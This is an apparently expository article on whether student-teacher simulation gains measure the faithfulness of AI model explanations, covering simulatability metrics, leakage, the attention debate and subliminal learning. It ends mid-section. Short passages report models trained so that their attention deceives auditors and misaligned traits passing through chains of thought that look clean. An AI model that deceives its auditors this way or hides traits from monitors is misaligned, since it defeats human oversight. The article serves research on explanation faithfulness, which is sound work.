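# Whether student-teacher simulation gains measure the faithfulness of model explanations

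## The simulation test and two meanings of faithfulness

Student-teacher simulation is a method for evaluating explanations of machine learning models. The teacher is the model whose outputs are being explained. The student, a person or a second model, tries to predict those outputs. Researchers compare how often the student is right with and without the explanations, and they credit the difference to the explanations.

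The simulation test exists because nobody can read a neural network's reasons directly from its internals. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some ten billion operations to label one picture, as Gilpin, Bau and colleagues note in *Explaining Explanations* (2018). People therefore rely on explanations. Some methods highlight the words in an input that mattered most. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write their own account of why they gave an answer (a self-explanation), and many produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. People and automated monitors now read chains of thought for signs of unsafe behavior, according to Hase and Potts (2026) in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. People want this text to be faithful, meaning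 that it correctly describes how the model reached its output. Faithfulness is hard to check because the true reasons are usually unknown, whereas anyone can count a student's correct predictions. This makes it appealing to treat a rise in the student's accuracy as a measure of faithfulness, but whether it is one is disputed.

The test goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers mostly trusted themselves to recognize an interpretable model on sight. They proposed experiments instead, including two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to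 give a different output. To make the counterfactual task scale, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had the experimenters edit the input and the person predict the output for the edited version. Later work on language models has largely kept that form.

### Measuring the gain

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) introduces its version of the test by comparing the teacher to a graduate admissions committee and the student to an applicant who wants to know how the committee decides. The applicant can study earlier candidates' files and the verdicts on them, then guess what the committee will do with new files. If the committee also gives its reasons for each old verdict, and those reasons are informative, an applicant who has read them should guess better about future candidates. A stock remark about the large number of applications would not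 improve the guesses, and neither would a reason that only restates the verdict.

Write $f_T(x)$ for the teacher's output on an input $x$, and $f_S(x)$ for the student's prediction of it. Simulation accuracy is the expected rate of agreement over test inputs:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The term in braces is 1 when the prediction matches the output and 0 when it doesn't, so in practice $A$ is the share of test inputs on which the student predicted the teacher's output correctly. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so an applicant who expects the committee to reject a brilliant candidate scores a point if it does, even if the rejection is a mistake. A student who knows the subject well could still score well by predicting correct answers for a teacher that is usually correct. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing their test items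 between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

The simulation gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

A student who already predicts well has little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

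$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the applicant predicts 70 of 100 verdicts correctly without the committee's reasons and 80 with them. The gain is 10 percentage points. The reasons removed a net 10 of the 30 errors, so the NSG is one third. An applicant who goes from 90 to 95 gains only 5 points but has an NSG of one half, so the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they made the student's predictions worse. When accuracy without explanations is already close to 100%, there are few errors to remove, so a few lucky guesses can change the NSG a lot.

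Both figures are averages, so they don't show what changed in individual cases. The applicant who went from 70 to 80 may have corrected ten mistakes, or corrected 25 and made 15 new ones. Hase and Potts count the two kinds of change separately. They call a chain of thought actively helpful when it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and actively harmful when it does the reverse.

### When the student sees the explanation

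Experimenters have used three protocols, and a gain in one of them does not guarantee a gain in another.

In the admissions example, the student sees explanations only while learning. Pruthi and colleagues train one student model on inputs and teacher outputs, train another on the same material plus explanations, and then test both on inputs alone. Hase and Bansal ran a comparable test with people. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new inputs, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. To benefit from the explanations, a student must learn something general from them that applies to unexplained cases. Pruthi and colleagues point out a loophole in this design, which is that an explanation consisting of all the teacher's weights would let a student model copy the teacher outright. They closed it by allowing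 only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted passages, and by using students built differently from the teacher.

A student can also see the explanation at test time, for the very input whose output it has to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, worked this way with written explanations. The danger is label leakage, in which the explanation gives the output away and the student need not understand any reason for it. One of their questions concerns what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, with exhaustion among the options; the explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A student could pick the teacher's answer from that sentence without reading the question. Leakage is the normal condition, too. By their estimate, human-written explanations leak the label about 85% of the time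 in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a dataset of sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues did not conclude that leaking explanations are bad ones. They checked whether the student could name the output from the explanation alone, split the cases into leaking and non-leaking groups on that basis, computed the gain within each group, and averaged the two figures with equal weight:

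$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

The third protocol, now common for language models, uses counterfactuals. The student reads the explanation of one answer and predicts the teacher's answer to a changed question. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who relies on this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too, and the experimenter can check by asking the model. Chen and colleagues measured the share of such expectations that were correct, without a comparison group that lacked the explanation. Mayne and colleagues added that comparison, giving their student models the original question, the teacher's answer and the changed question, first without the explanation and then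 with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the same comparison with both people and models as students.

The test depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues used records from real datasets, such as patient descriptions that differ in at most two attributes, and objected to counterfactuals that stray too far from the original question. For example, if a model concludes that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights, the changed question might be whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The student would then need to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which an explanation of the first answer can't be expected to include. Hase and Potts often insert a cue into the prompt instead, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain option, and use the same question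 without the cue as the counterfactual. If the chain of thought shows that the remark influenced the answer, the student can predict that the answer will flip when the remark is removed.

In this protocol, the explanation can't simply reveal the answer, because the explanation is for a different question. But the student knows the teacher's original answer in both conditions and may just repeat it. Hong and Roth measured this tendency separately.

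### Four properties of an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most of this literature draws on that distinction. A text generator trained on human-written explanations tends to sound convincing, but nothing in its training ties its output to the model it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and believes the reasons displayed beside the prediction. If those reasons are plausible but false, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons.

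Simulation was attractive partly because it offered an alternative to judging explanations by their plausibility. Hase and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly scored written explanations by their resemblance to human ones. Under that approach, if the right answer is A and the model outputs B, an explanation defending A scores higher than one defending B, even though the model chose B. A simulation test at least depends on the model's behavior, because the task is to predict its output. Its results also differ from users' ratings of explanations. Hase and Bansal found that these ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation.

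Completeness is an older notion. For Gilpin and colleagues, a complete explanation accurately describes how a system operates, and it is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. A printout of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete but almost useless to a reader. Their definition combines accurate description of the system's operation with success at anticipating its behavior, though the two can be considered separately.

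The faithfulness of an explanation can mean its behavioral predictiveness or its mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioral predictiveness is how well the explanation lets someone predict the teacher's outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is how accurately it describes the internal computation that produced them. Suppose the committee explains its verdicts by citing research experience. That explanation is predictive to the extent that applicants can use research experience to foresee the verdicts, and mechanistically faithful to the extent that the members actually weighed research experience when they voted. Old files would be enough to check whether the explanation is predictive, but someone would have to sit in on the meeting to check whether it is mechanistically faithful.

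Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for both meanings. Chen and colleagues report that earlier work usually assessed faithfulness by whether a predictor of any kind could recover the model's outputs from its explanations. They therefore call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is human. Under this definition, a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, even though a person could hardly use them to predict its outputs.

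Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, reject that usage. They argue that tests using only inputs and outputs measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model's answers and explanations could come from pathways that share no parameters and still appear consistent.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, draw the distinction differently. They call an explanation faithful in the explanatory sense if it reflects the model's decision process, and faithful in the causal sense if, in addition, the prediction depends on the reasoning text. An explanation written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense. They define this sense by the decision process but test it by changing inputs. In one of their examples, adding the word "joyous"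 to a sentence about four horses sharply shifts the model's verdict on whether the horses are scrawny, and its new explanation mentions that they are joyous. This shows that the word affected the output, but not by what process, which is what Parcalabescu and Frank want to know.

### What the step from gain to faithfulness assumes

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests of faithfulness and found that they rest on three assumptions, which they state but do not try to defend. The most important here is the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The "if and only if" combines two claims.

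One assumption is that models that reason alike will predict alike, so an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg place forward simulation under this assumption because a person who sees only the input and the explanation uses the explanation to make decisions, which can then be compared with the model's.

Anyone who reads a gain as faithfulness must assume the other statement, that models which predict alike also reason alike. The argument is roughly as follows. A student who has absorbed an explanation is in effect a second model, and its predictions now agree better with the teacher's, so it must also reason more as the teacher does. The student got its way of reasoning from the explanation, so the explanation describes the teacher's reasoning.

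The argument needs more than the Model Assumption. It also requires that agreement on the test inputs indicate agreement in general. The Model Assumption concerns models that agree completely, so a rise in agreement from 70% to 80% calls for a graded version in which closer predictions mean closer reasoning. Finally, the student must have improved because of what the explanation states about the teacher, rather than because the text helped it draw on useful background knowledge.

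The other two assumptions bear on particular protocols. The Prediction Assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Counterfactual tests rely on something like it when they use an explanation of one answer to predict the model's answer on a similar input. The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies the use of highlighted words as explanations, which Pruthi and colleagues used for text classification. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly say that they do not necessarily endorse this assumption.

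They do reject outright the related inference that explanations are faithful if they help users succeed at a task. A system could highlight random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false claim about what drove the model. The example does not by itself settle whether simulation gains measure faithfulness, because these users judge whether the output is correct, while a student in a simulation test predicts what the output will be.

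Current papers differ in what they take the scores to show. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures faithfulness by simulation accuracy, arguing that a faithful explanation should let an observer reproduce the model's decision-making. Hase and Potts call a chain of thought faithful when a student model that has read it correctly predicts the counterfactual answer. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, and they describe an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful. They also concede that better prediction alone does not confirm that an explanation contains the true decision criteria, so they added a control with explanations written by other models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same subtraction of accuracies to estimate how useful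 explanations are to people. Hong and Roth also treat the gain as a measure of usefulness, and they ask in part whether explanations that are not strictly faithful can still be useful.

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation helps predict the model's behavior. Taken strictly, this implies that an explanation that doesn't help is unfaithful. Concluding that a helpful explanation is faithful requires the converse, which could be false even if the principle is true.

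There are two claims to test. The first is that a gain implies faithfulness. Few researchers would hold this without exceptions, but a weaker version is enough for many purposes. A gain is evidence of faithfulness if faithful explanations produce gains more often than unfaithful ones do. That evidence is weaker when false explanations can easily help a student. The second claim is that faithfulness implies a gain. This requires that the student can use a true explanation and that the baseline is low enough to leave room for improvement. If the claim fails, a gain of zero doesn't prove that the explanation was false.

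## The original student-teacher experiment and what its scores track

Pruthi and colleagues ran their test mainly on movie reviews. The teacher was BERT-base, a pretrained language model that they trained further to label IMDb reviews as positive or negative. It labeled 93.5% of its test reviews correctly. They divided those test reviews into new training and test sets for the students. The explanations were highlighted tokens (words or pieces of words), and students saw the highlights only during training.

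The highlights came from seven methods for scoring how much each token mattered to the teacher. One uses attention, a network component that gives each token a weight when combining the tokens into a summary of the text. Integrated gradients measures how the output responds to each token as the input changes gradually from a neutral reference to the review. LIME runs the teacher on many altered copies of the review and fits a simple linear model to the results. Pruthi and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of tokens from every method, so that no method had an advantage from marking more text. The methods mostly chose different tokens. Attention shared 24% of its highlights with integrated gradients and 15% with LIME, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

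One of the two controls highlighted random tokens. The other encoded the teacher's label by highlighting the first 10% of the review if the label was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. Anyone who knew the code could tell the label from the highlights, but the highlights gave no reason for it.

### How the students learned from highlights

A network needs some training signal that makes use of the highlights, and Pruthi and colleagues tried two. Attention regularization is for students that have attention weights of their own. It adds a penalty when those weights differ from the highlights:

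$$L_{\text{attention}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_{\text{exp}}^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}}^{(i)}\big)$$

In the first sum, $\hat{y}_i$ is the teacher's label for review $x_i$, and the sum shrinks as the student gives that label a higher probability. In the second, $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted tokens and gives almost none to the rest, while $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own attention. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the student neglects highlighted tokens. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, but its stated purpose, to reduce the divergence, requires a plus.)

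Multitask learning instead gives the student a second job, which is to predict the highlights $e_i$ themselves:

$$L_{\text{multitask}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i; \phi, \theta)\big]$$

The labeling and highlighting tasks share the parameters $\theta$, and only the highlighting task uses $\phi$. If identifying the important words helps predict the label, training on highlighting should improve the shared parameters. A student without an attention mechanism can also learn this way.

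Before using a model as the teacher, Pruthi and colleagues checked that students could learn from human highlights. They used movie reviews in which people had marked the passages that would encourage or discourage a moviegoer. With 600 training examples, attention regularization raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Multitask learning didn't help at that size, but it added 1.4 points with 1,200 examples. They then erased the human marks at random, raising the probability of erasure from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and found that the student's accuracy fell as the noise increased (a correlation of −0.72).

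They offer this as evidence that the score tracks explanation quality, in what they admit is a simple sense. It is weak evidence about faithfulness, because people supplied both the labels and the highlights. The noise test shows that students do better with fuller highlights of what human readers find telling. It doesn't show that the score falls when an explanation misdescribes a model.

### Which explanations helped

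The table gives simulation accuracy, in percent, for three of the students. BERT-large is a larger model from the same family as the teacher. The BiLSTM is an older type of network that processes text in both directions, and the version used here has no attention. DeepLIFT and layer conductance are two more scoring methods that trace contributions back through the network.

| Highlights | BERT-base, attention regularization, 1,000 examples | BERT-large, attention regularization, 1,000 examples | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 examples |
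|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.6 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 94.0 | 78.1 |

For the BERT-base student, attention gave a gain of 2.4 points, or an NSG of about 0.28. Integrated gradients gave 1.1 points, and the student did slightly worse with LIME than with no explanation. The label code hurt the student's performance substantially, presumably because the penalty pulled its attention toward the start of every review, where the code was, and away from the words that carry the sentiment.

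A student could achieve most of the attention gain without learning anything specific to this teacher. The teacher is right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that always gave the correct label would agree with it about 93.5% of the time. The rise from 91.5% to 93.9% could therefore come almost entirely from getting better at judging sentiment, which the human highlights also taught. With 2,000 examples, the same student reached 95.2% agreement. Correct labels alone could not give that much, so the student must have reproduced the teacher's mistakes on at least 1.7% of the reviews.

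Attention raised the BiLSTM student's accuracy by 7 points, the label code by 6.3, and random highlights by 4.7. Only the gain from attention was statistically significant, and Pruthi and colleagues conclude that label codes do not beat the no-explanation control. Still, label codes and random highlights also came out slightly ahead of no highlights when the student had 8,000 examples. Having a second task to learn may help a weak student a little, whatever the highlights contain. If so, the fair way to measure what an explanation's content contributes is to compare it with a random explanation of the same form, because comparing it with no explanation overstates the contribution.

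The size of a gain also depends on how many training examples the student has. In a second task, the teacher answered questions about passages and marked which phrases in the question and the passage refer to the same thing. These explanations added 7.9 points to the student's score with 250 training examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and nothing with 16,000. The teacher and its method of explaining were the same throughout, so the faithfulness of the explanations did not change. A gain in this protocol therefore partly measures how many examples an explanation can replace.

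Rankings of the methods were more stable than the gains. Pruthi and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of methods the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. Changing one type of student's technical settings, such as its learning rate, barely changed the ranking ($\tau$ = 0.95). Across all combinations of student and training method, the average $\tau$ was 0.52, which means two students typically agreed on the order of about three pairs in four. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that some students may favor some explanations and recommend averaging over a varied set of students.

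They also tried people as students, as Hase and Bansal had done. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with highlights, and predicted the teacher's labels for the other 20. As in that study, the teacher had mislabeled half of the reviews. Workers who had seen random highlights averaged 75% accuracy, those with attention 69% and those with LIME 68%. None of the differences was statistically significant. There is therefore no evidence that the ranking, which holds for certain trained networks, also holds for human readers.

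### Comparison with tests on the teacher itself

Other measures of explanation quality need no student. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures from a benchmark called ERASER, work by deleting text and rerunning the teacher. If $f_T(x)$ now stands for the teacher's numerical output on the full review and $e$ for the highlighted tokens alone, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_T(x) - f_T(e), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_T(x) - f_T(x \setminus e),$$

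averaged over reviews. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the highlighted tokens alone nearly reproduce the output. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the output drops when those tokens are missing. Both measures are closer to mechanistic faithfulness than a student's accuracy is, since they intervene on the teacher's input and observe the effect.

LIME scored best on both sufficiency (0.06, where lower is better) and comprehensiveness (0.32). Attention scored 0.11 and 0.28, and random highlights scored 0.29 and 0.04. LIME therefore picked out the tokens the teacher was most sensitive to, but it did not help the BERT-base student. DeepLIFT was the second most helpful method for BERT-large, even though its sufficiency of 0.39 was worse than that of random highlights.

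On average, the student rankings agreed only moderately with sufficiency and comprehensiveness ($\tau$ = 0.39), and agreement varied widely between students. For the BiLSTM without attention, agreement with sufficiency was 0.76. For BERT-large with attention regularization, it was −0.06, and agreement with comprehensiveness was 0. If student gains and these two measures all tracked faithfulness, agreement should not depend this much on the choice of student.

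The comparison shows that the two kinds of test measure different things, but not that the student test is the one at fault. A review with 90% of its words missing is unlike anything the teacher saw in training, so the teacher's output on it may reveal little about how it handles whole reviews. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME also has an advantage here, because it is built from the teacher's outputs on altered reviews.

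The original paper describes the improvement in simulation accuracy as an indicator of an explanation's utility, and its conclusion refers to the value of explanations in a student-teacher framework. Later papers moved the claim closer to faithfulness. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) lists the test among faithfulness metrics but notes that this notion of faithfulness is tied to usefulness. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which optimizes explanations for the student, states the framework's key assumption that a student trained with good explanations should simulate the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none. This assumption does not specify what makes an explanation good.

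An explanation's usefulness to the student also depends on how it is presented. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used one attribution method to find the parts of a passage that most influenced a teacher model's answer, then worded the findings in several ways. Another language model, the student, read the explanation and predicted the teacher's answer to a second question about the same passage. With Llama-3-8B as the teacher, a fixed template quoting the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 16.9 points, while a template naming the most influential token lowered them by 0.3. A more fluent sentence, written by a language model from the evidence the method selected, raised them by 1.7. The attribution method described the teacher equally well in all three cases, so most of the variation came from the unit of evidence (sentence or token) and the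 wording.

### The dispute over attention

The most helpful explanations in the original experiment were based on attention, whose faithfulness as an explanation was already in doubt. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined attention in BiLSTM networks. They reasoned that if attention shows which words are responsible for an output, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving it to other words should change the output. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting the word was only about 0.3. Jain and Wallace also often found different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to "was", with everything else fixed, left the output effectively identical, though a heatmap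 would now highlight a different word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new ones separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete adversary models to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping their attention as different from its attention as possible. This worked, though the results were less dramatic than Jain and Wallace's. On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 0.90.

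They then ran a test that resembles the student experiment. They took the attention weights from each model and used them, held fixed, in a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights on all words, 0.905 with the original model's attention weights, and 0.700 with the adversary's. Unlike the students of Pruthi and colleagues, the simple network also had the weights at test time, and it was scored on predicting the correct labels rather than on agreeing with a teacher.

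Wiegreffe and Pinter took the result as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words. But the result also makes it hard to read such scores as faithfulness, because the adversary used its own weights to reach its predictions, just as the original did. Both sets of weights accurately recorded one step in a computation, yet the original's weights helped the simple network and the adversary's harmed it. A BiLSTM can attend to an uninformative word and still classify well, because its internal representation of that word also carries information from the surrounding text. The simple network has no such representations, so it benefits only from weights that fall on informative words. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) exploits this ability to classify well while attending to uninformative words, training models whose actual attention weights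 might deceive an auditor.

None of this proves that the highlights in the student experiment were unfaithful. The dispute was mostly about BiLSTM networks, whereas the teacher in the student experiment was BERT. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in a simpler network that averages over words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their adversaries are a reason for caution if one wants the one true account of a model's decision. The student experiment shows that attention highlights are useful to students, which both sides of the dispute could accept.

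Attention highlights may also have succeeded because of their format, since attention regularization trains the student's attention to match the highlights, and these came from another network's attention. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a BiLSTM student that has no attention and learns by multitask training. Attention highlights helped that student too, and with 8,000 examples they gave the best result of any explanation type, 88.3% compared with 85.1% without explanations.

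The answer is partly successful. A convenient format can't fully explain attention's gains if a student without attention also benefits. But with 4,000 examples, attention ranked third for that student, behind layer conductance and integrated gradients. Attention won most clearly with the student most like the teacher. It led the next-best method by 1.3 to 1.6 points in every condition for BERT-base, and by 0.4 to 1.0 for BERT-large. Some of its lead probably comes from the similarity between student and teacher.

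### Transmitting outputs instead of reasons

Explanations can also help a student by carrying information about the teacher's outputs. Pruthi and colleagues withheld explanations at test time to avoid the simplest case, label leakage.

Hase and colleagues instead adjusted for leakage with their LAS score, which gives equal weight to the gains from leaking and non-leaking explanations. On a dataset of sentence pairs, one model's explanations let the student predict 99.97% of the model's outputs, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points, about the same as for explanations written by people. With another model's explanations, the student's accuracy was 93.7% and the adjusted score was −15.8.

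Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem. The score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and a few explanations can swing it if nearly all do. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 explanations only encode the label and that the student would have guessed 70% of those outputs anyway. The leaking group then shows a gain of 30 points. The one remaining explanation counts as much as the other 999 together, so the final score is 65 if it corrects the student's guess, 15 if it changes nothing and −35 if it misleads the student. Even a score of 15 would look good next to the 4.3 points for human explanations.

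It is also uncertain which explanations leak. Three authors played the student on 600 items, and their leakage labels correlated only moderately with the model's (0.53). In 87 cases they could recover the output from an explanation when the model could not, so the adjusted score would count those explanations as non-leaking.

Withholding explanations at test time avoids these difficulties, but it doesn't guarantee that a gain comes from reasons. Suppose the admissions committee marks every old file with a score out of 100 and gives no reasons. An applicant who sees that one candidate got 51 and another 98 learns more than from the verdicts alone, and will probably predict new verdicts better. Yet the scores only describe the committee's outputs in more detail, without explaining its reasoning.

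Highlights can hold such information. A typical IMDb review in the version Jain and Wallace used has 179 tokens, and the choice of which 18 to highlight can encode about 80 bits, while the label takes only one. Nobody has shown that ordinary highlighting methods encode a teacher's confidence this way. But the label code in the original experiment carried only the label, so its failure to help BERT students doesn't show that richer codes would fail too.

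The extreme case is a student that copies the teacher's weights, a loophole that Pruthi and colleagues closed. Such a student would predict the teacher perfectly without representing any reason in a form that a person could use. Pruthi and colleagues accept, though, that the weights are a reasonable explanation of a very simple model, such as a linear one with a few parameters.

### Subliminal learning

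Training on a teacher's text can change a student in ways unrelated to the text's meaning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every continuation that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. That student named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student through chains of thought, even when the researchers kept only those with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment.

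The effect needs a student that starts from the same model as the teacher. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. The later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly to include base models whose behavior matches. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the pattern. If student and teacher share a starting point, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

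This suggests another way a simulation gain could arise. If a student shares its teacher's base model, training on the teacher's explanations might make it behave more like the teacher because of statistical patterns the teacher leaves in the text. The student's predictions would then improve even if every stated reason were false. No published experiment seems to have tested this with explanations.

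There is reason to think the effect would be small. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission depends heavily on how the student is trained. It was strongest with certain settings of LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transmission also depended on the prompt. In one setup, a student that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standing instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 13%, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

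What students learn from a teacher may also be too crude to help them predict it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and from one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The second group had picked up the topic but got the attitude wrong, so they would mispredict their own teacher. The result varied by trait, as students of a teacher that hated the color crimson rarely called it their favorite.

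In the original experiment, the BERT-base student and teacher started from the same pretrained model, so they met the condition for subliminal learning. The BiLSTM students did not meet it, yet attention highlights helped them too. A gain that also appears when the student and teacher have different base models is unlikely to be subliminal. Subliminal learning is also less of a concern when a student only reads explanations and does not train on them, because Cloud and colleagues found that models shown the numbers in a prompt could not reliably detect the teacher's trait.

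## How much of the gain comes from the teacher's own information

In tests of language models, the student usually reads the explanation without training on it. The student may benefit from information about this particular teacher, or from material that any well-informed writer could have supplied. Chen and colleagues could not separate these two benefits, because their students always had the explanation. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer and explain yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and then had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators, acting as the students, judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up. Chen and colleagues dropped the follow-ups for which it implied none, over 40% of the total. The model gave the implied answer to about 80% of the rest.

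The researchers considered 80% low. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of it came from the explanations, since a student who knew only the original answer might have done nearly as well. In a check that comes close to a baseline, they took questions the model had answered correctly and made it defend the wrong answer. The figure fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure depends strongly on which answer an explanation defends. But defending the wrong answer also misinforms the student about the answer itself, so the drop doesn't show how much the reasons help a student who already knows the answer.

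### Eighteen teachers and five students

Mayne and colleagues made the missing comparison in a study published at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Six of their seven datasets are tables of records. Three describe patients (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), and the others describe employees, census respondents and bank customers. A template turned each record into a short description, and the teacher made a yes-or-no judgment about it, such as whether an employee was likely to leave soon. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

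Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of an original question and a counterfactual. For the six tables, the counterfactual was another record that differed in at most two features. The dilemmas have no fixed features, so Mayne and colleagues paired scenarios that differed in who was in each group.

The 18 teachers came from five model families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each gave a verdict, an explanation and a list of the factors that mattered most. The five students were also language models, and the main results average over them. Without explanations, they correctly predicted 64% to 75% of a teacher's answers, depending on the teacher. Explanations added 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is an NSG of 11% to 37%. The smallest teacher, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG, and Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, had the highest. Among the larger models, size made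 no consistent difference. GPT-5.2 scored 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%.

The students can't have gained much simply by getting better at the task, as they may plausibly have done with the movie reviews. GPT-5.2 gave the correct verdict on about 67% of records, averaged over the six tables, and Gemma 3 27B on only about half. A student who learned the correct verdicts would therefore often mispredict these teachers.

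It is less clear that the gain came from information about how the teacher produced its answers. For the Qwen teachers, Mayne and colleagues also showed students the chain of thought in place of the explanation written for the user. The students consistently gained less from the chain of thought, even though it can influence the answer and so might be expected to reveal more. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the important factors are harder to find in a text about five times as long. This is reasonable, but it means that the score depends on how easy an explanation is to use as well as on what it discloses.

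### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help the student as much as the teacher's own. They replaced each teacher's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question. The student still had to predict the teacher. The table shows the average NSG for the best three models in each family (Gemini 3 had only two) and the share of the teacher's own NSG that the replacement explanations recovered.

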